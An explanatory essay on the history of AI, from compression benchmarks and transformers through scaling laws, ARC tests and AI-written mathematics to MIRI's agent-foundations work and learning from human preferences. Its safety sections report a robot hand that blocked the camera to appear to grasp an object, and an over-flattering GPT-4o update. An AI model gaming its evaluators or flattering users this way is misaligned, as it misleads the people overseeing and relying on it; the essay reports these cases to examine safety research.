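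Noam Chomsky had doubted the approach since the 1950s. His sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Neither had appeared in English before, so he thought a statistical model would rule out both equally. Fernando Pereira disproved this in 2000 with a simple statistical model that groups words into classes. It makes the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

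Other doubters thought that words get their meaning from the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded people. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus does not know what the words refer to. On his page, Hutter answers this kind of objection with the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and suggests that a large enough body of text reveals meanings through the relations between words. Keller could still touch things, so she is an imperfect example. If the octopus argument is right, a system trained only on text will fail at requests it has not seen before, and researchers could test that.

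Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn language from unlabelled text alone, and he said it was "not known" whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

Mahoney and Hutter picked the right task but set rules that excluded the method that succeeded. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the program as well as the compressed file, so that nobody can hide the text in the program. It also allows only one ordinary processor core and no graphics chips, on the grounds that they discourage original ideas. Mahoney thought a data set much larger than a gigabyte would produce worse language models, since a program could simply count how often phrases occurred. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years. It calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to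 compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, while the contest file is only one gigabyte.

The record listed on Hutter's page, about 116 megabytes, comes to 0.93 bits per character. That is well within Shannon's range for human readers, but the programs that achieved it can't hold a conversation. The comparison is rough because the file contains a lot of predictable mark-up. Even so, a good compression score turned out to be poor evidence of general ability.

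### From word vectors to the transformer

The line that led to today's models began with ways of turning words into numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained a small network to predict the words near each word in a text. In doing so it learned a list of a few hundred numbers, or vector, for every word, and similar words got similar vectors. In a toy version with two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness, "king" might be (9, 9), "man" (1, 9) and "woman" (1, 1). Then:

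king − man + woman = (9, 9) − (1, 9) + (1, 1) = (9, 1)

This is about where "queen" should be. Nobody had told the network about royalty or gender.

A word has the same vector in every sentence, though, even when "bank" means a riverside in one and a business in another. In 2014 researchers at Google built a translator from two recurrent networks, which read or write one word at a time while updating a running summary. The first network compressed the source sentence into one vector, and the second wrote the translation from it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio found that a similar system did badly on long sentences. They let the second network look back at all the source words and give each a weight, a mechanism called attention.

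The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), dropped the running summary and used attention throughout. In "the dog crossed the road because it was hungry", the model has to work out what "it" refers to. It computes a query vector for "it" and a key vector for every word, and scores each word by how well its key matches the query. If "dog" scores 3 and "road" scores 1, and we ignore the rest, the weights are:

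dog: e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

road: e¹ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 0.12

The model then updates the vector for "it" with a weighted average of information from the other words, mostly from "dog". It does this many times in parallel and through many layers. Training sets all the weights that produce the queries and keys.

A recurrent network can't process the 500th word until it has processed the 499th. During training, a transformer processes all the positions at once, which suits graphics chips well. In 2017 this looked like a narrow success. The main result of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, was a better English-to-German translator, trained in three and a half days on eight chips.

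### What larger models gained

OpenAI used transformers to predict ordinary text, and made them larger. By 2020 researchers there had found that the prediction error fell smoothly as models, data and computing grew. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like Shannon's entropy, the constant 1.69 is the uncertainty that no model of any size could remove.

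DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, so the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Most of the avoidable error came from having too little text. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same amount of computing:

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

In a 2024 re-analysis, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the fit and revised the constants, but Chinchilla did beat Gopher.

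The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose only slightly, from about 13.6% to 14.4%, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60% to almost 68%. The formula let companies forecast a model's prediction score before they paid to train it, but not what the model would be able to do.

### Tasks nobody trained the model for

Everyone expected larger models to get better prediction scores, including people who thought the models only memorised phrases. The better scores were therefore little evidence for or against that view (in Bayes' rule, their likelihood ratio was close to 1). The surprising results came from tasks the developers had not set.

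*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. When researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article, GPT-2 wrote a summary. It answered questions about a passage better than three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of that task. It could also translate a little French, although its training text included only about 10 megabytes of French, which OpenAI had failed to filter out. But the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and the translations were far worse than those of specialised systems.

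GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many. Users could give it a few examples of a new task in the prompt, and it would often continue the pattern with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it got every two-digit addition problem right and 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI's next-largest version managed two-digit addition only about half the time. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found just 17, so the model can't have looked up most of the answers.

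GPT-3's performance was unlikely if deep learning works for perception and little else. On the invented figures used earlier, the 2013 evidence had left that view five times as probable as the view that deep learning works for most intellectual tasks. If GPT-3's performance was four times as likely on the broader view, the odds in favor of the narrower one fell from 5 to 1 to 5 to 4. The multiplier is debatable, but successes of this kind could change these odds, while further successes with photographs could not.

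"Tasks nobody trained it for" needs some qualification. The web is full of summaries, translations and sums, so the model had seen examples of these tasks, though nobody had labelled them as such. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Training on next-word prediction also affected what the models could do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the procedure is identical. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better at such tasks but still showed some of the same pattern.

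Since then, most tests of generality have covered many subjects at once, as MMLU does. GPT-3 scored 44% on it, against 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Even the strongest models still have uneven results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Another problem is that exam questions and their answers spread across the web and end up in the next model's training data.

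### Chollet's objection and the ARC tests

François Chollet's objection goes deeper than leaked answers. He holds that a high score doesn't measure intelligence at all unless we know what the system started with and how much practice it had. Roughly, leaving out the information theory in his formal definition:

intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same level of skill, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent. With enough data, a developer can train a system to nearly any level of skill at a fixed task, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would handle the next task.

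Chollet built a test on this idea in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The puzzles need only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on old ones should help less.

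For five years, results on the test supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years and much scaling later, GPT-4o scored about 5%. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 76%, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a real breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He could also object to the cost, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, later verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle.

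The foundation responded with harder tests. On ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games whose controls, rules and goal players must work out by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game, but the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

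GPT-6 Astra got two scores on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The harness for the higher score used features that OpenAI had designed to manage a long history of moves. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

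Which score is better evidence of generality depends on how specialised those features are. If they contain knowledge of how such games work, like the chess knowledge in Deep Blue, then people did part of the work. If they only help a model keep track of any long task, then the 99.9% is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, and the standard harness understates it. A description of memory management fits the second reading better. In either case, comparing the two scores doesn't show progress over time. That requires comparing Astra's 62.7% with the earlier results.

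That is still a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months, on a test built to resist practice. Chollet can reply, perhaps correctly, that developers might have trained on thousands of similar games, in which case the skill would again come from practice. But each new test lasted less time than ARC-AGI-1, and a method that learns new kinds of puzzle this quickly, even with expensive practice, is hard to describe as narrow. His formula also leaves room for argument about how to compare models with people. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the comparison depends enormously on whether pretraining counts as the equivalent of evolution or of a single lifetime's practice.

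### Theorems by the hundred

In 2013 Sinick compared AI research to proving famous theorems one at a time, whereas general AI would need something like an algorithm that could prove them all. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from one unreleased model, so part of his analogy can now be tested literally.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). The problems came from geometry, number theory, algebra, computer science and other fields. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. The average result used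 about as much computing as three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the claimed success rate at 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, with 63% of those problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

This is much closer to Sinick's general algorithm than to his theorems proved one by one. He had expected work on one theorem to help only slightly with another, but some of the new papers depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions uses two other results from the same release. A 9% success rate is also more informative than a list of successes, because we know roughly how many attempts it came from. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to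 solve.

All of this assumes that the proofs are right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated two others that relied on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI also repaired 14 more papers, and that a company representative said it had released about half of the results without full verification.

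The best evidence comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results had a full Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share at about a third. Lean can show that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement is the theorem they care about. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed this across the release. Checking the statement is easier for some results than others. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the Lean check. But that result didn't come from the company's usual procedure, so it is weaker evidence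 about what one prompt can do.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland told *Scientific American* soon after the release that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results had no Lean proof. For a good part of the release, the only independent confirmation was therefore a computer check.

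OpenAI's larger claims show why the limit matters. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that its Lean code and its written paper contain different proofs. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In October OpenAI said its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. When the 1,147-page manuscript came out, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the experts' assessments mostly compared the Lean code with the stated claims. He said the claim that the work solves half of the prize problem is simply untrue.

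Work by other companies supports the broader conclusion. In November, Quanta Magazine reported that the start-up Axiom Math had used AI to translate into Lean the proofs of two of the three theorems Sinick named, the Weil conjectures and the classification of finite simple groups, and that independent experts were satisfied. Mathematicians had proved both long before, so the AI was translating and checking existing proofs, but one method handled both. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that, according to a group of independent mathematicians, several proof-checkers had accepted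 every step. Mathematicians have only begun to study how the proof works.

However, Sinick meant his theorems to stand for intellectual tasks in general, and mathematics is only one kind of task. It is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers and so supply endless reliable rewards. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the model's training was specific to mathematics. The results refute the idea that each theorem needs its own method, but they don't show whether a method that works across mathematics also works for running a business. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

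### Whether language models will be enough

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, and the survey took place before most of the results in the last two parts of this section. Someone who thinks scaling alone will fail could still expect language models to be a large part of whatever succeeds.

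Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, goes further. In September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 500, that is less than 1%. The formula is right, but its assumptions don't hold for current systems, which can notice a mistake and go back. The 7/8 result has a 199-page paper and a Lean proof. If a proof of that length takes 100,000 tokens, an uncorrected error rate of one in 10,000 would leave about one chance in 22,000 of it containing no mistakes.

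LeCun's other, better argument is that text leaves out most of what a small child or a cat knows about how objects move and what actions do, because nobody needs to write it down. He is working on "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data. Developers now train language models on images and video as well, but no robot is yet as generally competent as a child in an ordinary kitchen. How much this counts against language models depends on whether AGI means doing most intellectual tasks, for which it may hardly matter, or most human jobs, for which it matters a lot.

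Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI. He can cite Lean as support, since the most trustworthy mathematical results come from combining a neural network with a rule-based checker. But the language model finds the proof and writes the code, while the checker only accepts or rejects it. Someone asking which line of research contributed most to these results would therefore choose language models.

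In a 2025 interview, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) had argued that general methods that use more computing power always beat methods built on human knowledge in the end. But he said language models learn what people would say rather than what happens when one acts, so they have no goal in the world and no way to learn from experience on the job. Companies have since answered part of this by training models on the results of their own attempts. His objection about learning on the job is stronger, because a typical model's weights stay fixed after release. Such a model can keep notes on a new job but doesn't improve at it as an employee would over six months. The zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues gave models for long-term memory reflected the same weakness.

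Those who expect current methods to suffice mostly point to past progress. Sceptics named one barrier after another, including arithmetic, reasoning, Chollet's puzzles and original mathematics, and models overcame each with the same basic ingredients. This is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim about a barrier, but weaker evidence that no barriers remain, because developers work hardest on whatever they can score automatically. Goertzel complained in 2014 that researchers chose tasks to suit the method, and his complaint applies here too. Of the three tasks he listed, language models can now do a fair job of writing a newspaper article but not of working as a bicycle messenger, and their command of languages comes from text rather than from experience of the world.

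Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that even if nobody invented a better algorithm, existing ones could automate most office work, given enough of the right data for each job. Chollet could agree and still deny that the result was intelligent, since companies would be paying for data to train one skill at a time. A system with enough of these skills would count as AGI under a definition that concerns only what a system can do. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and GPT-2, thinks the models still generalise far worse than people do. If he is right, companies would have to keep paying for data whenever a job changed, and jobs with few records, or whose results take years to judge, would be automated last.

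## Two lines of AI safety research begun before the design of general AI was known

Sinick's original complaint in 2013 was about safety research. People who build an image recogniser can test it, but anyone who wants to make AGI safe before it exists has to guess what it will be like. According to Sinick's many-designs claim, that guess would almost certainly be wrong. MIRI bet on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, a line of research called agent foundations. A group at OpenAI and DeepMind bet that AGI would come from training neural networks, and looked for ways to train them on what people want.

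### What MIRI expected from agent foundations

In its technical agenda, MIRI argued that foundational research would make it easier to later develop aligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue the goals their makers intend. It wanted to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers had not foreseen.

The most careful outside assessment came from Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) described four main problems. An agent needs a way to form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself, and a way to make decisions when others can predict what it will do. It has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has no time to work out, such as whether a very long number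 is prime. It also has to decide whether to trust a more powerful successor whose reasoning it can't simulate, which was the subject of the tiling paper.

Dewey and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research and settled on a simple version. They argue that after some point, people will no longer be able to correct an advanced AI. If its builders lack a satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. Basic science has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted, as Turing's work did, so it might supply that account.

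Nate Soares, who then headed MIRI, mostly accepted this summary, but he didn't think AGI would need bug-free code or a proof of safety. He expected that most serious flaws would simply stop a system from working. He worried more about small early decisions that are very hard to reverse, and gave an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that run past the end are still a major source of security holes.

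The example shows that a small design decision can cause trouble for decades. It supports agent foundations less well, because people could compare the two ways of storing text without a theory of ideal computers. Soares's better examples were Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories engineers use.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory and that a badly designed AI could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 25% chance that MIRI's work would apply to advanced AI. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of that work would significantly help people build aligned systems if they had little other alignment research to use, and a 10% chance after accounting for other research.

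He had found no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He thought that if such descriptions were going to apply to advanced AI, some should already apply to existing systems.

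He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risks. Dewey did not think MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities explained this, because the reviewers understood the papers and some found parts of them impressive. However, he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up, so by his own account experts sometimes overlook good work from MIRI.

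His remaining reason was that training AI to reason and make decisions from human examples and feedback looked more promising. One commenter suspected that this approach, which Paul Christiano had done most to develop, looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise.

Dewey still wanted some of MIRI's work to continue, because he thought a 10% chance of being very useful was worth funding when hardly anyone else would pay for it. His estimate is a billion times the 1-in-10^10 chance Sinick had used to illustrate the many-designs claim. A well-informed sceptic could therefore doubt that the research would apply and still give it much better odds than that.

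### What agent foundations produced

The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. If the probabilities were prices in a betting market, no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This solved a theoretical problem, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

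In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate, mostly unpublished research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A MIRI staff member wrote in 2021 that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to matter so much. MIRI doubted that anyone could align deep learning, so it had bet on finding an approach to AI that would be easier to align, though it expected that this would probably fail. In 2024 MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned mainly to policy and public communication. Its agent-foundations researchers left that year to work independently.

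Some of them still study tiling. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport replaced the 2013 paper's agents, which act on proofs, with agents that maximise expected utility, their probability-weighted average payoff. They asked when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself.

One of their examples shows why an agent might want to. A being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth:

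0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

An ordinary agent that has seen heads will refuse, since paying would only lose it $10. So before the toss, it would prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Under updateless decision theory, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

To turn this into a theorem, Demski and his co-authors assume that an agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is then another plan that produces the same behaviour without it:

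expected utility of self-modifying plan = expected utility of its double

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying. The result applies to an agent that chooses its entire plan in one calculation, which no powerful agent could do in practice. For an agent that decides as it goes along, they first had to assume that its separate decisions never work against each other. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and then tried to replace it with weaker ones. They say that tiling theorems need a lot more work before they yield much practical advice.

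In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski (2026) describes a follow-up paper as an incremental improvement on an earlier one. The earlier paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were certain, while the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. According to a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific progress and another to represent an AI's, and asks when the first should trust the second.

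Papers on language models have begun to cite the tiling paper too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the obstacle from Löb's theorem to argue that a self-improving model can't fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists tiling as related work. These citations suggest that the question is still relevant, but neither paper uses a tiling theorem to make a real system safer.

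People close to agent foundations disagree about what it has achieved. In August 2026 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. In the discussion that followed, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that it had little connection to aligning the AIs now in development, and was "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Another participant doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory. A defender replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin, and others pointed out that only a few people had seriously tried to find such a theory.

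The reply is fair as a warning against giving up early. But Newton's and Darwin's theories are successes, and nobody compiles a list of the simple theories that people looked for and never found. A small amount of effort also makes the lack of results less informative, but it doesn't make success likely.

### Teaching a goal by comparing clips

By 2017, reinforcement learning worked well where a program could calculate the reward, as in Atari games. But nobody knew how to write a formula that rewarded scrambling an egg well. A person could score each attempt, but training took hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for anyone to watch.

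Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by training a second network, called the reward model, to predict people's judgments. The agent tries some behaviour, and a person sees two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each moment a reward, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. The agent trains on those rewards, and people then compare clips of its new behaviour.

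The reward model treats the totals as a prediction of the person's choice:

P(person prefers clip A) = e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, the predicted probability that the person will choose A is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73. If the person chooses B, training lowers the rewards for what happened in A and raises those for what happened in B. People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that 10% of choices were random, which reduces the 0.73 to 0.71. They also trained several reward models at once and mostly asked about pairs for which the models' predictions differed.

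| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | Succeeded |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded |

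The robot and Atari tasks had known rewards, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only for scoring. Most of the people who compared clips for these tasks were contractors, who were given one or two sentences of instructions and took three to five seconds per pair. In the Atari games, the agent couldn't pass the first level of Q*bert, where short clips were confusing. But in the racing game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

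The last three tasks are the most relevant to safety because they had no existing reward formula. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so these tasks don't show how well the method works when the feedback comes from people unfamiliar with it.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the reward model reflected only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Asking for comparisons throughout training helped, since people could correct the agent's behaviour as it appeared. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with recordings of people playing.

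Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, co-wrote the 2017 paper. That July he explained his approach to the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who summarised it in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei thought an intelligent system had to predict, act and have goals, and that researchers had neglected goals because many of their tasks, such as winning at Go, had simple ones. He thought that if AGI arrived while people were still new to specifying complex goals, they might not have enough experience to get it right.

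Amodei wanted safety research to be valuable as ordinary machine learning, even to someone who did not care about AGI. Researchers would then find out quickly whether their ideas worked. When Kaufman asked why companies wouldn't do such research anyway, Amodei said they would invest too little in it because it was difficult and would pay off more in the long run. He thought the research would be most urgent if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

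### From simulated robots to chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI soon applied the method to language models, using two pieces of text instead of two clips. This work led to InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, which was an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of four answers gives six pairs. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

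*What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) quotes the finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on preferences and sample answers did more to produce answers people liked than making the model over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, used the same kind of training.

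Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much of this came from the comparisons. Christiano believes ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo doubts this, and reads the InstructGPT results as showing that people preferred the small model even to a 175-billion-weight model trained on sample answers. He also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had no preference training and produced some fairly unhinged replies. Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison within one family of models.

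Preference training is still a standard part of building a chatbot in 2026. AI models now make many of the comparisons, often by following principles that people have written. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the compared pairs. For mathematics and programming, companies rely more on rewards that a computer can check. But they still use the basic idea from 2017 to build today's most general AI systems, so it is directly relevant to AGI if AGI develops from those systems.

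### Why wide use is not evidence of safety

A method can become part of AGI without making it safe. Preference training rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, which may differ from what is good. In one of OpenAI's early tests, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the object and the camera, so it looked to the people watching the clips as if it was holding the object.

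Language models have a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People noticed the fault within days, but they may not notice one in a system whose work they can't check. Many safety researchers expect that people will usually be unable to check AGI's work.

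The InstructGPT comparison isn't evidence against this objection. It measured how much people liked the answers, and the model had been trained to produce answers people liked. The result is strong evidence that the method makes models more useful, but it would have been much the same whether or not the method could control a system more capable than the people judging it.

Dewey had hoped for something more ambitious: training an AI to reason in ways people approved of, so that it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The reasoning models described earlier fit this poorly, because their training often rewards a correct final answer without checking whether anyone would approve of the steps. His forecast that learning from people would suit advanced AI looks accurate, but developers have only partly adopted the version he thought would make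 it safe.

Ngo objects instead that the research mainly made AI more capable. He argues that little of the engineering differed from what someone trying to advance AI as fast as possible would have done, and that ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano defends the research by arguing that holding back would have hidden what the models could do and led to faster, more abrupt progress once people noticed. Ngo answers that progress takes time, so an earlier start usually means getting further. Both arguments depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is very hard to know. But Ngo's objection makes sense only if the research mattered to the development of AI, so it counts against the view that nobody could do relevant work in advance.

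### Working now or waiting

In 2013 Sinick favoured waiting until the design of AGI was clearer, while Yudkowsky feared that too little time would remain by then.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out what this choice depends on for research into risks that could destroy humanity's future. He called the argument for waiting "nearsightedness", because distant problems are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade on safe self-improving AI might discover that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that others would have done the same work anyway. He therefore thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

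But some kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, and that learning a field is going in the wrong direction saves more effort the earlier it happens. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each stage finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure how much this need for sequence mattered, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

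He assumed that roughly human-level AI was a long way off. Surveys at the time put the median date at 2040 or 2050. He later added Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some specific research early, as a hedge against AGI arriving soon. In that case, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra hour of research will matter more than it would in a crowded field decades later.

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose AGI will arrive in 20 years, and a team working on an approach that applies to it has an 8% chance of solving the safety problem in each year of work. If the team starts now, it has to guess, and its approach has a 10% chance of applying. Over 20 years its chance of success is:

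0.1 × (1 − 0.92^20) = 0.1 × 0.81 = 8%

If the team waits until the design is clear, five years before AGI, its work will certainly apply:

1 − 0.92^5 = 34%

Waiting is about four times as good as starting now. But if the design becomes clear only one year before AGI, both give 8%. The table also includes some mixed plans.

| Plan | Design clear 5 years before | Design clear 1 year before |
|---|---|---|
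| Start now and keep to one approach | 8% | 8% |
| Wait | 34% | 8% |
| Start now, and switch if the approach doesn't apply | 39% | 15% |
| Train a second team while waiting, then use both | 57% | 15% |
| Start now on an approach with a 50% chance of applying, and switch if it doesn't | 58% | 45% |

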